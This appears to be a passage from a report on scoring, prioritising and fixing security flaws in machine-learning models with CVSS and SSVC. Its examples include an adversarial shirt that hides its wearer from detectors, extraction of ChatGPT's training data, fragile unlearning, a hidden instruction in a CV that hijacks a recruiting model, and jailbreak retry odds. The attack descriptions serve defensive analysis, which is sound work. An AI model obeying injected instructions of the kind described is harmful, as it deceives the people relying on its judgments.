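CVSS version 3.1 introduced an Extensions Framework, which lets scorers add metrics while keeping the official ones. SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as suggesting it for fields such as privacy, safety, cars and healthcare. An extension for machine learning could record how often an attack works and whether it transfers to other models. Researchers can measure both, as Xu and colleagues did for their shirt. The extension could also record what the model's output controls, but for a general-purpose model the scorer would again be guessing. An extension would therefore improve the description of the attack more than the estimate of its consequences.

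### Who supplies the scores now

Who scores a flaw matters more when the rules allow more than one answer. FIRST expects the organisation that maintains a product, or a third party acting for it, to produce the base score. For years, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also provided its own scores. When a vendor withheld details, NVD analysts assumed the worst case.

The Hacker News reported that when NIST narrowed its analysis of CVEs in April 2026, it stopped routinely adding its own severity score if the CNA had already given one. NIST now reanalyses a modified record only if the change materially affects the data NIST had added, though anyone can request a reanalysis by email.

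NIST said in its announcement that the changes would stabilise the database while it developed automated systems. NIST aims to process entries in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Entries outside its priority groups get no automatic score. Neither do unprocessed entries published before 1 March 2026, unless they are in that catalogue.

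For a flaw in an AI product, the score will therefore often come from the vendor alone. A vendor knows its product best, and a company that sells a finished alarm system can say what happens when the detector fails. But vendors also have a reason to assume a mild worst case. If a detector's publisher scores the flaw as if the detector were used to sort photos, the result is 5.3, and NIST will not normally publish a higher score beside it. Gradient descent has no vendor, so CERT/CC would have to choose the score itself if it ever assigned an ID.

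FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector string too, which lets outsiders check the score. The string is more informative than the number because many strings can yield the same score, as FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* notes. But readers can't tell from A:H that the scorer was thinking of a car. A publisher of scores for trained models could add a sentence naming the deployment it had in mind, so that an operator could see whether the score applies to hers.

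## Setting priority with SSVC

With the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a security team reaches a decision, such as installing a patch during the next regular maintenance, without calculating a score. A CVSS score doesn't specify what to do or how soon. Jonathan Spring, Allen Householder and three co-authors described SSVC in an SEI white paper in 2019 and at a workshop in 2020, according to CERT/CC's *SSVC*, the project's public repository.

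Spring and Householder, two of SSVC's inventors, also co-wrote the paper on machine learning. They were therefore recommending their own method when they and their colleagues wrote that SSVC "would be more easily adapted" to flaws in ML algorithms. The remark comes straight after the implausible CVSS score of 10.0, and they gave no argument for it there.

### A decision in place of a score

CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* gives the example of a developer whose product includes a vulnerable library but never uses the vulnerable part. The library's maintainer wants to patch it quickly, while the developer has little reason to worry. One severity score for the library can't reflect both positions, so SSVC rates the risk to a particular stakeholder.

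CERT/CC has built models for three kinds of stakeholder. Suppliers distribute software and decide how urgently to develop a patch. Deployers run the software and decide how urgently to install one. Coordinators do neither, as CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Coordination Decisions* points out, so they decide instead whether to take on a report and, later, whether to publish anything about it. An organisation can have several roles. For example, a carmaker that uses someone else's detector deploys the detector and supplies cars.

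For each decision, an analyst answers a few questions, which CERT/CC calls decision points, by choosing each answer from a short list of values. A table then gives the outcome for every combination of values, without weights or formulas. One row of the deployer's table, quoted in CERT/CC's *Using SSVC*, gives the outcome "scheduled" for a flaw with a public proof of concept, controlled exposure, no way to automate the attack and a medium effect on people.

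CERT/CC often draws these tables as decision trees, but its *Understanding SSVC* explains that this is a convenience and the order of the questions makes no difference. It also says that a method should accommodate different stakeholders in its main functions, not in "hard-to-use optional features". The phrase seems to refer to features like the environmental metrics in CVSS, which an operator can leave blank.

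### The deployer's table

The deployer's model in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* has four decision points:

| Decision point | Values |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; public proof of concept; active, meaning reliable evidence that real attackers are using it |
| System exposure | Small, for a local program or tightly controlled network; controlled; open, for the internet or a similarly accessible network |
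| Automatable | Yes, if attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw; otherwise no |
| Human impact | Low; medium; high; very high |

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 combinations. Each leads to one of four outcomes:

- **Defer:** do nothing at present.
- **Scheduled:** act during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** act at the next opportunity, working overtime if necessary.
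- **Immediate:** put all resources into the fix, pausing normal operations if necessary.

Human impact combines safety with the effect on the organisation's mission. The safety scale follows IEC 61508, an international safety standard. For physical harm, minor injuries are "negligible", major injuries are "marginal", one death is "critical" and several deaths are "catastrophic". The mission scale runs from a slight degradation to the failure of everything the organisation exists to do. Either a catastrophic safety impact or a complete mission failure alone makes the human impact very high.

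The notes accompanying the table differ slightly from it. They list a broader decision point, Utility, where the table has Automatable. They also suggest that, when there is no sign of exploitation, a very high human impact always leads to out-of-cycle action. In the table, this happens only if exposure is open and attackers can automate the attack. The walk-through below follows the table.

### One pattern, a car and a photo application

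Suppose a vehicle maker runs driverless taxis and a software company runs a website that collects holiday photographs of people into an album. Both use the same object detector, and researchers have published a clothing pattern that hides the wearer from it.

| Decision point | Taxis, if one person could die | Taxis, if several people could die | Photo application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept |
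| System exposure | Open | Open | Open |
| Automatable | No | No | Yes |
| Human impact | High | Very high | Low |
| Outcome | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Scheduled |

The researchers' paper counts as a proof of concept because CERT/CC accepts any well-known method of exploitation, even if nobody has released working code. An attacker can't automate the attack on the taxis, since somebody wearing the shirt has to walk in front of one. A script could paste the pattern into thousands of pictures and upload them to the photo website, but the worst result is an incomplete album.

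Surprisingly, the first and last columns show the same priority, "scheduled", for a flaw that could kill a pedestrian and one that spoils a photo album, although the photo service's flaw has almost no urgency. CVSS exaggerated the danger of the photo service when an analyst scored it by the worst case. SSVC doesn't, but it gives the two deployers different priorities only if the vehicle maker expects more than one death.

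The vehicle maker might also rate human impact "very high" because of the effect on its mission, if a fatal accident would end the whole business. But if one death would stop only the taxi service and the company could keep selling cars, the safety impact would be critical and one essential function would fail. CERT/CC's current definitions of human impact don't cover that combination, so the maker would have to choose between "high" and "very high", and that choice determines the outcome.

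Exposure is also awkward, because CERT/CC defines it in terms of networks, as how hard it is to reach a system from the open internet. The taxi's camera might have no network connection, so a literal reader could choose "small", and the outcome would be "scheduled" even with several deaths. "Open" is the sensible value, because the camera faces a public street and the maker can't control who walks past it, but an analyst has to interpret the definition to choose it.

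The vehicle maker can correct its result by editing the outcome column of its table, which is the main way CERT/CC recommends that organisations adapt SSVC. For example, it could require out-of-cycle action for any flaw that has a public proof of concept and might kill one person, and the photo company's table would stay the same. An organisation that changed the CVSS formula in this way could no longer call the result a standard base score.

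### The same pattern at the coordinator's desk

CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* describes a model with seven decision points and three outcomes for new reports. CERT/CC can decline the report, track it without taking overt action, or coordinate a response, which may involve technical analysis, notifying vendors or publishing.

"Utility" in this model means how useful the exploit is to an attacker. It depends on whether the attacker can automate the attack and whether each target is rich in resources ("concentrated") rather than not ("diffuse"). An attack is "laborious" if neither is true, "efficient" if one is, and "super effective" if both are. The shirt attack is laborious because each wearer fools one camera at a time.

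The table compares the published paper with a private report of the same pattern from researchers who had first tried to reach the detectors' maintainers.

| Decision point | What CERT/CC asks | Published paper | Private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report public | Are the details already public? | Yes | No |
| Supplier contacted | Has the finder made a good-faith attempt? | No | Yes |
| Report credibility | Is the report credible? | Credible | Credible |
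| Supplier cardinality | Is there one supplier or several? | Multiple | Multiple |
| Supplier engagement | Is the supplier taking part? | Unresponsive | Unresponsive |
| Utility | How useful is the exploit? | Laborious | Laborious |
| Public safety impact | Could it cause major injuries or comparable harm? | Significant | Significant |
| Outcome | | Decline | Coordinate |

If the maintainers had answered the private report and were working on it, CERT/CC would only track the case. For the published paper, contact with the maintainers makes no difference, whether or not they replied. CERT/CC declines public reports unless there are several suppliers, a super effective exploit and a significant effect on public safety. It coordinates in 8 of the 96 combinations in which the report is already public and declines in the rest.

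Declining cases that are already public is reasonable for a coordinator with limited staff when the flaw is in ordinary software. Once the details of a browser bug are public, the vendor and its customers will probably hear about it. That is less likely in machine learning, where, according to Spring and colleagues, researchers have little contact with the people who deploy models and tend to publish without warning them. A research paper can therefore be public without any taxi operator knowing about it, and CERT/CC would decline the case because the paper is public.

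CERT/CC's own note on gradient descent might not pass under the current table. The flaw had been public for years, affected many suppliers and could endanger people in cars. Spring and colleagues thought attackers could automate its exploitation. The result would therefore depend on whether the analyst considered the targets concentrated, which is hard to say of an algorithm that people use in both toys and data centres.

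A second table, in CERT/CC's *Coordinator Publication Decision*, would be more favourable to both flaws. Its outcome is to publish if a proof of concept exists, no supplier is cooperating, and a note from CERT/CC would draw useful attention to what is already public. But CERT/CC expects to publish only about cases it has agreed to coordinate, so a declined report wouldn't normally reach this table. CERT/CC can reconsider a declined case later. It also advises other coordinators to customise the triage table, and a coordinator that specialised in AI could give less weight to whether a paper is already public.

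Report credibility should count for more in triaging ML flaws than it does in CERT/CC's table, because a finder can submit a detector's failures and leave out its successes. CERT/CC says it declines reports that aren't credible, but under its table such a report still leads to coordination if there are several suppliers, a super effective exploit and a significant safety impact.

### Exploitation starts in the middle and tends to stay there

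An ML flaw usually becomes known through a paper that describes how to exploit it, so analysts will rarely answer "none" for exploitation. For deployers, this mostly doesn't raise the flaw's priority. If an analyst changes "none" to "public proof of concept" and keeps the other answers the same, the outcome changes in only 6 of 24 cases.

Suppliers are more exposed to the problem. Their model, in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, combines exploitation with utility, technical impact and public safety impact. The same change alters the supplier's outcome in 9 of 12 cases. If the safety impact is significant, a supplier never has to act immediately before a proof of concept exists, but has to in five of the six combinations of utility and technical impact once one does. A publisher that considers its detector's use in cars could therefore have to act immediately, repeatedly, as researchers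 publish new attacks.

Deployers have the opposite difficulty. Changing the exploitation status from "public proof of concept" to "active" changes their outcome in 19 of 24 cases, and the outcome "immediate" is possible only with active exploitation. But "active" requires reliable evidence of real attacks. A break-in to a mail server may leave traces in its logs, whereas a detector fooled by a burglar's patterned shirt records an empty room, just as it would after an ordinary error.

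So an ML flaw may remain at "public proof of concept" even while people are exploiting it. For deployers, 18 of the 24 combinations with that value lead to "scheduled", which means a fix during regular maintenance. A team with fifty vulnerable models could get that result for nearly all of them, which is no more help in choosing where to start than fifty "critical" CVSS scores.

### Total and partial control

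Technical impact appears in the supplier's table but not in the deployer's or the coordinator's triage table. It is "total" if the attacker gains complete control of the vulnerable software or access to all the information on the system. CERT/CC suggests that analysts ask whether the attacker can run any software, trigger every action the vulnerable component can perform, or get an account with full privileges. If the answer to all three is no, the impact is "partial".

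The shirt's impact is fairly easy to rate. The wearer can make the detector miss him, but can't make it report a bus or an imaginary crowd, so the impact is partial. The detector's publisher would have to work on the flaw out-of-cycle. The flaw in CERT/CC's note on gradient descent is harder to rate, because it lets an attacker force any label he chooses. Choosing labels is all a classifier does, so the impact is arguably total. If the other answers stayed the same, a "total" rating would change the outcome to "immediate".

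An attack on a classifier often works only some of the time. CERT/CC's "partial" rating includes an "importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", but CERT/CC gives no figure for how low the chance has to be. The rating also depends on the system around the model. Suppose a sticker on a road sign makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen label in 60% of video frames. If a car acts on a single frame, the attack succeeds 60% of the time. If the car waits for ten frames in a row to agree, and the frames are independent, the attack succeeds in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of attempts. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figure is probably higher. The model's publisher may not know which kind of car will use the model.

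The choice between "partial" and "total" technical impact changes the supplier's decision in 5 of the 18 combinations of its other answers, so analysts who disagree about technical impact will often reach the same decision. This is an advantage of having only four outcomes. In the gradient descent example, however, the disagreement would determine whether the supplier had to drop everything else.

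### Scheduling work when there is no patch

The SSVC outcome determines when a deployer should install something, which CERT/CC describes as usually a single patch or a bundle of patches. For the taxis, "out-of-cycle" would mean installing a corrected detector at the next opportunity, but there may not be one.

When there is no fix, CERT/CC advises the deployer to mitigate the vulnerability, for instance by shutting down a service or adding security controls, or to accept the risk. "Out-of-cycle" is then a deadline for finding a safeguard or accepting the risk, which is still useful to a manager.

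A mitigation can also change the answers. CERT/CC's example is testing the barriers that keep a robot away from people, which may reduce the safety impact. The vehicle maker could similarly add a radar that stops the taxi when the camera misses someone. If the worst remaining harm were a major injury and the effect on the business were limited, the human impact would fall to medium and the outcome to "scheduled".

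The maker would find it harder to justify changing a system's exposure from open to controlled with an input filter that tries to recognise adversarial patterns. For that change, CERT/CC requires that the mitigation reliably interrupt the attack and that the attack be detectable quickly enough for someone to respond. Spring and colleagues noted that researchers had quickly shown most advice on defending ML systems to be inadequate, so the maker would need to test the filter against attackers who knew about it. Installing a fix normally completes the SSVC analysis of a system, but a team that relies on a mitigation has to keep checking that it still works.

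### How far the 2020 claim holds

The claim that SSVC is easier to adapt is most convincing for its outcomes. An organisation can change what it does about a flaw without persuading anyone else to change a formula, and a deployer can account for how it uses a model by answering one of the decision's ordinary questions. Organisations have already customised SSVC for other purposes. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* recommends CISA's version to organisations that must consider how a vulnerability affects others, and says this version closely resembles the coordinator's tree.

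Adapting the questions is harder. The problems with the taxi's exposure, the undetected burglar and the unreliable sticker come from the definitions of decision points, which CERT/CC discourages organisations from changing because it wants everyone to share a vocabulary. It does encourage them to define new decision points. A vehicle maker could add one for how reliably an attack works in its own cars, with values such as "rarely", "often" and "nearly always". Three values would triple its table from 72 rows to 216, and someone would have to choose an outcome for each new row.

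We did not check whether anyone has tested SSVC on ML flaws since 2020. The walk-through of the patterned shirt is an illustration and can't replace such a test. CERT/CC describes SSVC as testable. In a simple first test, several analysts could independently take the same twenty ML reports through the tables, half of them for a vehicle maker and half for a photo service. The organisers could then count how often the analysts chose the same values and how often their disagreements changed the decision.

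## Deciding what counts as a fix for a trained model

A warehouse owner who schedules work on the patterned shirt also needs a way to tell when the work is finished. This is easy for a mail server, because the vendor corrects the buffer overflow in version 3.3 and an operator who installs that version can consider the flaw fixed. Spring and colleagues define a fix as a patch that removes the vulnerable code, or the retirement of the vulnerable system, whereas a mitigation leaves that code in place. One of their examples of a mitigation is security professionals' advice to expose SMB, a file-sharing protocol, only to a trusted local network. This keeps most attackers away from SMB's flaws without correcting any of them.

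Both definitions refer to vulnerable code, and a trained model may not have any.

### Why there is no faulty line to replace

The program that runs a detector mostly multiplies the numbers in an image by the model's weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers. The detector can miss the person in the shirt even when every line of the program is correct, because the mistake comes from the combined effect of the weights. An engineer who adjusts the weights to correct this also changes the detector's output for other images. In 2020, Spring and colleagues wrote that researchers could not isolate the root causes of such flaws.

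Spring and colleagues therefore expected any CVE IDs for algorithms or models to stay open for an unknown length of time. The IDs themselves are permanent, so "open" here means that the flaw stays on each operator's list of unfixed flaws. The researchers imagined owners who know exactly which of their systems are vulnerable to which attacks but can do nothing about it. They admitted that this was a bit overdramatic, since an owner can still restrict access to a system or decide that it isn't worth the risk.

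Read literally, their definition makes retirement the only possible fix for a flaw in a model's weights. That seems too strict, because it would exclude Apple's improved Face ID models, but the usual alternative is vague. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) says "patching" an AI vulnerability is difficult to define precisely, though people often take it to mean retraining the system so that it no longer has the original vulnerability.

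CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability depends on what an attacker can do, which suggests a more workable test. A change is a fix if nobody can cause the reported violation in that system afterwards, and a mitigation if somebody still can, but less often, with more difficulty or with less harm. By this test, the warehouse owner can fix the alarm without changing the detector. Most retraining is only a mitigation, because nobody can rule out a pattern that fools the retrained model.

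CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had similarly modest expectations of patches in *Securing AI*. It found that they often fix ML flaws only partly, at significant expense or with a significant loss of performance, and recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations over patches.

### Places to intervene

Spring and colleagues list several points at which an operator could deal with an adversarial pattern, from the scene in front of the camera to the software that acts on the detector's output. The warehouse owner could also retrain the model or retire it, which makes seven options in total.

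He could first try changing the environment. During the day, a guard at the gate can keep the shirt out by enforcing a dress code. At night the dress code does little, because a burglar would ignore it, and a guard who could stop the burglar would make the detector unnecessary. A carmaker has even less control over what its cars encounter. Clearing stickers off a road doesn't help against projected patterns, which CERT/CC says researchers had already demonstrated by January 2020.

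The printed shirt is much less effective against an infrared camera, but that camera's detector is also a trained model, which other clothing may fool. If the owner keeps both cameras and the alarm sounds when either detects a person, the burglar has to fool both, but if it sounds only when both detect one, perhaps to reduce false alarms, he only has to fool the old one. An owner who removes the old camera can close his entry for the shirt, although the replacement has the same general weakness.

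Software in front of the detector could look for suspicious patterns, or blur each image slightly to disrupt them. This stops someone who copied a published shirt design, but probably not someone who creates a new one to get past the filter. According to CERT/CC's note, defences that rely on pre-processing the data fail against an adversary who knows about them.

Retraining changes the detector itself. CERT/CC called adversarial training the only well-tested defence for a model that must face hostile inputs, and advised developers to test their models against public libraries of known attacks. A detector trained on pictures of people in patterned clothes will recognise those patterns and probably similar ones, but an attacker can then search for a pattern that fools the retrained detector. For the attacks CERT/CC knew of in 2020, the search took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.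 Retraining can also be too expensive, and *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns that there is rarely any guarantee that it won't introduce further vulnerabilities, so the developer has to check, for example, that the new detector still detects people in raincoats.

Monitoring can shorten a series of attacks, but it doesn't remove the flaw. It needs information from a source other than the detector, because the detector misses the intruder. For example, if a motion sensor registers movement at a door where the detector detects nobody, a guard has a reason to watch the recording, although the first burglary may be over by then.

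A check after the model can use the same motion sensor straight away. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever something moves, unless the detector positively identifies the warehouse cat. The shirt hides its wearer from the detector but doesn't make him look like a cat, so it no longer prevents the alarm. This comes close to a fix for the shirt, even though the detector is as easy to fool as before. A falling box would set off a false alarm, and a burglar could still avoid the alarm by finding a pattern that the detector takes for a cat. CSET includes redundant sensors among the real-world obstacles that published attacks on ML tend to leave out.

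Finally, the owner could retire the detector and put contact sensors on the doors. That removes the flaw from this building, but he can no longer tell a burglar from a cat, and the same detector may still be running in his other warehouses.

### Blocking a leak and removing the data

A company can respond to data leakage by blocking one way of extracting the data or by trying to remove the data from the model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to extract several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data, including a real email address and phone number. Their account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes the exploit, which was a certain kind of prompt, from the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised a significant part of its training data and that prompts could divert it from its usual behaviour.

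OpenAI could stop the exploit by training the model to refuse such prompts or by filtering them out. The researchers compare this to a firewall that drops any web request containing a particular database command. The program behind the firewall is still open to SQL injection, and attackers can look for a different command. OpenAI did block the pattern. A reporter who tried to repeat the attack received a refusal, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. The refusal shows that the exploit had stopped working, but not what training data the model still retained.

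ChatGPT had also looked safe before the discovery. It almost never revealed training data under standard tests, probably because OpenAI had trained it not to. The new prompts made it do so about 150 times as often. The researchers therefore recommend testing the base model, which has not yet had that training, as well as the finished model and the complete service.

Removing the data means changing the weights, which researchers call machine unlearning. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget and *A* the training procedure, which involves some randomness. Exact unlearning requires an operation that produces weights with the same probability distribution as

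*A*(*D* without *F*),

the result of training again from scratch without *F*. Giving the same answers to a list of test prompts isn't enough, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out.

Retraining a large language model in this way is often infeasible, so developers usually adjust the existing weights *θ*₀ instead. Most methods that do this by optimisation look for new weights *θ* that make a sum of the following kind small:

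*aL*<sub>forget</sub>(*θ*) + *bL*<sub>keep</sub>(*θ*) + *cΩ*(*θ*, *θ*₀).

In a simple version, the first term falls as the model gets worse at reproducing *F*, the second rises as the model gets worse at everything else, and the third rises as the weights move away from their original values. The developer chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to balance the three terms. No term measures whether the influence of *F* has gone, so a model may reach a low total by learning to avoid an answer that it could still give. Even full retraining fails to remove a patient's address if it also appears in a record that was mistakenly left out of *F*.

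Assistants that keep notes about their users also have copies outside the weights. The survey by Xu, Du and colleagues describes an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in an assistant's memory and then deleted the original entries. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the extraction score after deletion was 0.22, because summaries of the deleted entries had survived. Writing new summaries reduced it to 0.10, and deleting everything reduced it to zero. Stored text is thus easier to deal with than weights, because an operator who finds every copy can delete them all. However, the audit didn't test whether later updates might bring a secret back.

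### Whether unlearning lasts

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that unlearning is better at hiding information than at removing it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) attributes the failures to "cover layers", parts of the model that hide harmful knowledge still stored elsewhere in it. The paper proposes finding the blocks that hold the most harmful knowledge and treating them separately.

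Some of the earlier optimism came from easy tests. Evaluators usually check only a model's most likely answer, which is convenient because it is the same every time. But chatbots commonly pick their words partly at random. *Leak@k* (2025) argues that leakage can build up over repeated requests, and that averaging the results hides this. One randomly chosen word can start a leak, because once a model has produced the first piece of a secret, it is much more likely to produce the next.

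Unlearning is also more likely to fail in a conversation than on isolated questions. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that interaction could often recover knowledge that had seemed forgotten. Stronger unlearning appeared to hold up better, but often because the model's behaviour had become rigid. A company that counted only successful extractions would record this as progress, even though its customers would notice that the chatbot had become worse.

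Further training can also restore what a model was made to forget. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this by making a version of Llama 2 forget a set of facts and then training it on the same facts again. Models treated with older unlearning methods recovered the facts quickly, while those treated with the paper's new method resisted relearning better. Any model can learn facts from fresh training, so the fair comparison is with one that had never seen them, and the new method fell short of that standard. It looks like a real improvement, but it is still a mitigation under the test for a fix.

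*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise says that studies keep finding current techniques fragile. But few studies test whether removal lasts, so the evidence is incomplete on both failure and success. In a survey, Xu, Du and colleagues compared the tests in five prominent studies of standalone language models. Two of the studies had retested the removal after changing the model, which Xu, Du and colleagues consider a limited substitute for monitoring it over time. None of the five had checked every place and route from which the information might return.

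### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

The recruiter whose language model reads CVs has similar choices. Microsoft has found that marking text as data makes injection harder, and training the model to favour the recruiter's instructions may also help. A filter could reject CVs that contain known attack phrases, but David C of the NCSC is wary of this because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

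He puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the system can do. One design rule he likes came from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An applicant can't send interview invitations or search the personnel files, so a model reading his CV shouldn't be able to either. If separate software enforces the rule, a hidden instruction can't make the model do these things. The restriction counts as a fix for those two violations, provided that the model doesn't regain the permissions while the instruction is still in its context.

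Even with the restriction, the hidden line can make the model rate a weak applicant highly. That was the original complaint, and the recruiter bought the model to rate applicants. He can read the CVs himself, accept some manipulated ratings or stop using the model.

A jailbreak of a public chatbot is harder still to fix, because the harmful result is the text itself, so the only permission to remove is the permission to answer. Further training and filters on the input or output can make forbidden answers rarer, and unlearning might reduce the model's knowledge of weapons, though the doubts just described about its durability apply. These are all mitigations, and they have drawbacks. For example, a filter strict enough to catch most requests about explosives will also block some chemistry students' legitimate questions.

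SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because a decade of breaches led developers to adopt safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, for which developers have no equally complete remedy.

### What a lower success rate achieves

Suppose a chatbot's developer trains it against a reported jailbreak, and the attack's success rate falls from 40% to 2% a try. This sounds like a closed case. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, however, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

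1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 50, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Before the change, he had the same chance after two tries (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), so he now needs about 25 times as many tries.

How much that helps depends on how easy it is to try again. A script can send 50 prompts to a chatbot in a few minutes. A burglar who has to walk into the warehouse each time, and sets off the alarm whenever his shirt fails, probably won't make 50 attempts, so a 2% success rate may be low enough to deter him. The same rate could therefore be a reason to close the warehouse's case but not the chatbot's.

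Failed tries can also expose the attacker. If each try has a 2% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that the attacker fails at least ten times before first succeeding. David C recommends logging a model's failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal its early stages. If a service can recognise failures and suspends an account after five of them, an attacker has only about a 10% chance of succeeding with a single account, but may open more.

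The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the developer tests 100 prompts, of which 98 never work and two always do. The average is again 2%, but anyone who finds one of the two can use it every time and share it with others. An average over many prompts is safest to rely on when no prompt works much more often than the rest, so the developer should also report the success rate of the prompt that works most often.

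### Hosted models and released weights

Most people use ChatGPT through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can change the model or add a filter without asking anyone to install anything, whereas some customers take months to install a patch for ordinary software. OpenAI can also limit the number of tries, watch for failures and withdraw a bad update.

However, several companies may host the same model, and a hosted fix reaches everyone at once only if everyone uses the same deployment. After OpenAI acted on the 2023 leak, a reporter found that the prompts no longer produced stray text in OpenAI's own interface to GPT-3.5 but still did in a copy on Microsoft's Azure service. He could not verify that the text came from the training data, according to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Outsiders also can't inspect the weights, so they may not know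 whether a company has changed the model or put a filter in front of it, or whether a later update has undone the change.

A developer can publish better weights and delete the old ones from its website, but it can't recall the copies already on other people's computers. The warehouse owner wants a detector that notices burglars, so he has good reason to download the new weights once he hears about them. But someone who downloaded a language model to extract private data or get forbidden instructions will want to keep the old file, and the new release doesn't stop him from using it.

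The protections around a hosted model don't come with its weights, either. Someone who runs a language model on their own computer can leave out the filters, make as many attempts as they like and train the model further. The results on relearning therefore matter most for released models, where the developer can't control later training. Publishing a corrected version may even help an attacker, since Xu, Du and colleagues cite research showing that comparing the weights before and after unlearning can expose what the developer removed. So the developer has to do most of the testing and removal before the first release.

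One advantage of released weights for defenders is that the file doesn't change. If the warehouse owner tests a detector in March, he is still running the same detector in September, though attackers may have improved. A customer of a hosted model may have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates it.

### Closing a case

If "fixed" and "unfixed" are the only choices, a team will either leave nearly every ML case open or call mitigations fixes. More precise labels would help, especially if each label came with the events that would reopen the case:

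| Status | What the team must show | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit blocked | The reported input no longer works | A variation of it works |
| Mitigated | Attackers who know about the defence succeed less often than a limit the team set in advance | A better attack, a change to the model, or cheaper tries |
| Fixed in this system | The system no longer has the means to commit the violation | Someone restores the permission or component |
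| Retired | The system is out of use, including its copies | A forgotten copy turns up |

OpenAI's response to the 2023 leak would qualify as "exploit blocked" on the public evidence. The recruiter's restrictions would count as "fixed in this system" for invitations and personnel files. The manipulated ratings would need a separate entry.

"Mitigated" is the hardest status to award fairly. Xu, Du and colleagues propose a rule for unlearning that also suits other changes to a model. Before testing, the team chooses the routes by which the violation could occur, the attackers' abilities and the times at which to test. The fix passes only if the attack's remaining success is low enough in every combination of these, the model still does its job well enough, and its other behaviour hasn't changed too much. If a test is missing, the claim is unsupported, and the team can't turn a failure into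 a pass by dropping the component that failed.

The warehouse owner might require that the new detector miss someone in patterned clothing on no more than 1 in 100 walks and still find at least 98 in 100 people in ordinary clothes. The testers would use the published shirt and new patterns designed against the new weights, by day and by night. For a hospital's assistant, the routes through which patient data could leak matter more. If there are five routes, and the hospital has tested four and the assistant has passed on three, then 80% of the routes have been tested and 60% have passed, so the case stays open. These percentages depend on how the hospital divides up the routes, so it should publish the list.

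The number of tests needed can be a serious obstacle. To support the limit of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 independent walks without a miss. If a chatbot's developer wants an attacker to have less than a 1% chance of succeeding in 50 tries, the success rate must be below about 1 in 5,000 per try. Showing that takes roughly 15,000 tests without a successful attack. Software can run the chatbot tests overnight, but 300 walks through a warehouse take several days and need people to wear the unusual shirts.

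Even then, the result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. ChatGPT did well on the standard tests of memorisation until someone found a new prompt. A fixed date for retesting limits how long a team relies on an outdated result, but the next attack could appear at any time. The publisher of a free detector also doesn't know how hard it is for an attacker to make an attempt in other people's buildings. It can report the attacks it used and the success rates it measured, and leave each operator to decide whether the rates are low enough. A vendor that sets its own limit and runs its own tests has an interest in passing, so customers have good reason to ask for the limit before they see the results.

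## Working out whom to notify, and when

*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) repeats CERT/CC's description of what happens after somebody discovers a flaw. The people who know about it keep asking what they should do about it, and "who else needs to know what, and when". They can stop when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

The obvious party to notify about a bug in a mail server is its vendor. Earlier disclosure advice was written for cases with one finder and one vendor. Security Magazine reported that FIRST updated its guidelines to address flaws that could affect many vendors at once, which that advice did not adequately cover. Householder no longer finds it useful to separate two-party cases from multi-party ones, because so many of CERT/CC's cases involve a component that several vendors share. A trained model is also a shared component, and a more awkward one than most, because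 people often alter it before passing it on.

### What each party can change and know

Seven kinds of party may stand between a model's training data and the person who relies on its answers. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model, hosts it and sells ChatGPT.

| Party | What it can change | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Future versions of the data set | Where the data came from, but often not who trained on it |
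| Maintainer of the training framework | The training code and its default settings | Which versions of the code have a mistake, but not what people built with them |
| Base-model developer | The weights of the next release, and the warnings published with it | The training data and method, but not everyone who downloaded the model |
| Fine-tuner, who trains the model further | The weights of its own version | Which model it started from, but perhaps not what data went into that model |
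| Model host | Its download pages, and filters if it also runs the model | Its account holders, and any ancestry that uploaders declare |
| Product integrator | Which model the product uses, what the model may do and what checks surround it | Its own design and its customers |
| Deployer | How and where people use the product, and whether to switch it off | What harm a failure would cause, but perhaps not which model is inside |

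The base-model developer can correct the weights without knowing who needs the corrected version. A hospital may know exactly which mistakes would hurt a patient, but not whose model its software contains.

### An invented case

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a language model that reads documents. A legal software firm trains it further on contracts, a charity trains it on medical letters, and a student trains it on customer complaints. All four versions are on the same hosting site. Of the twelve products that use them, four use the original, three the contract version, three the medical version and two the complaints version.

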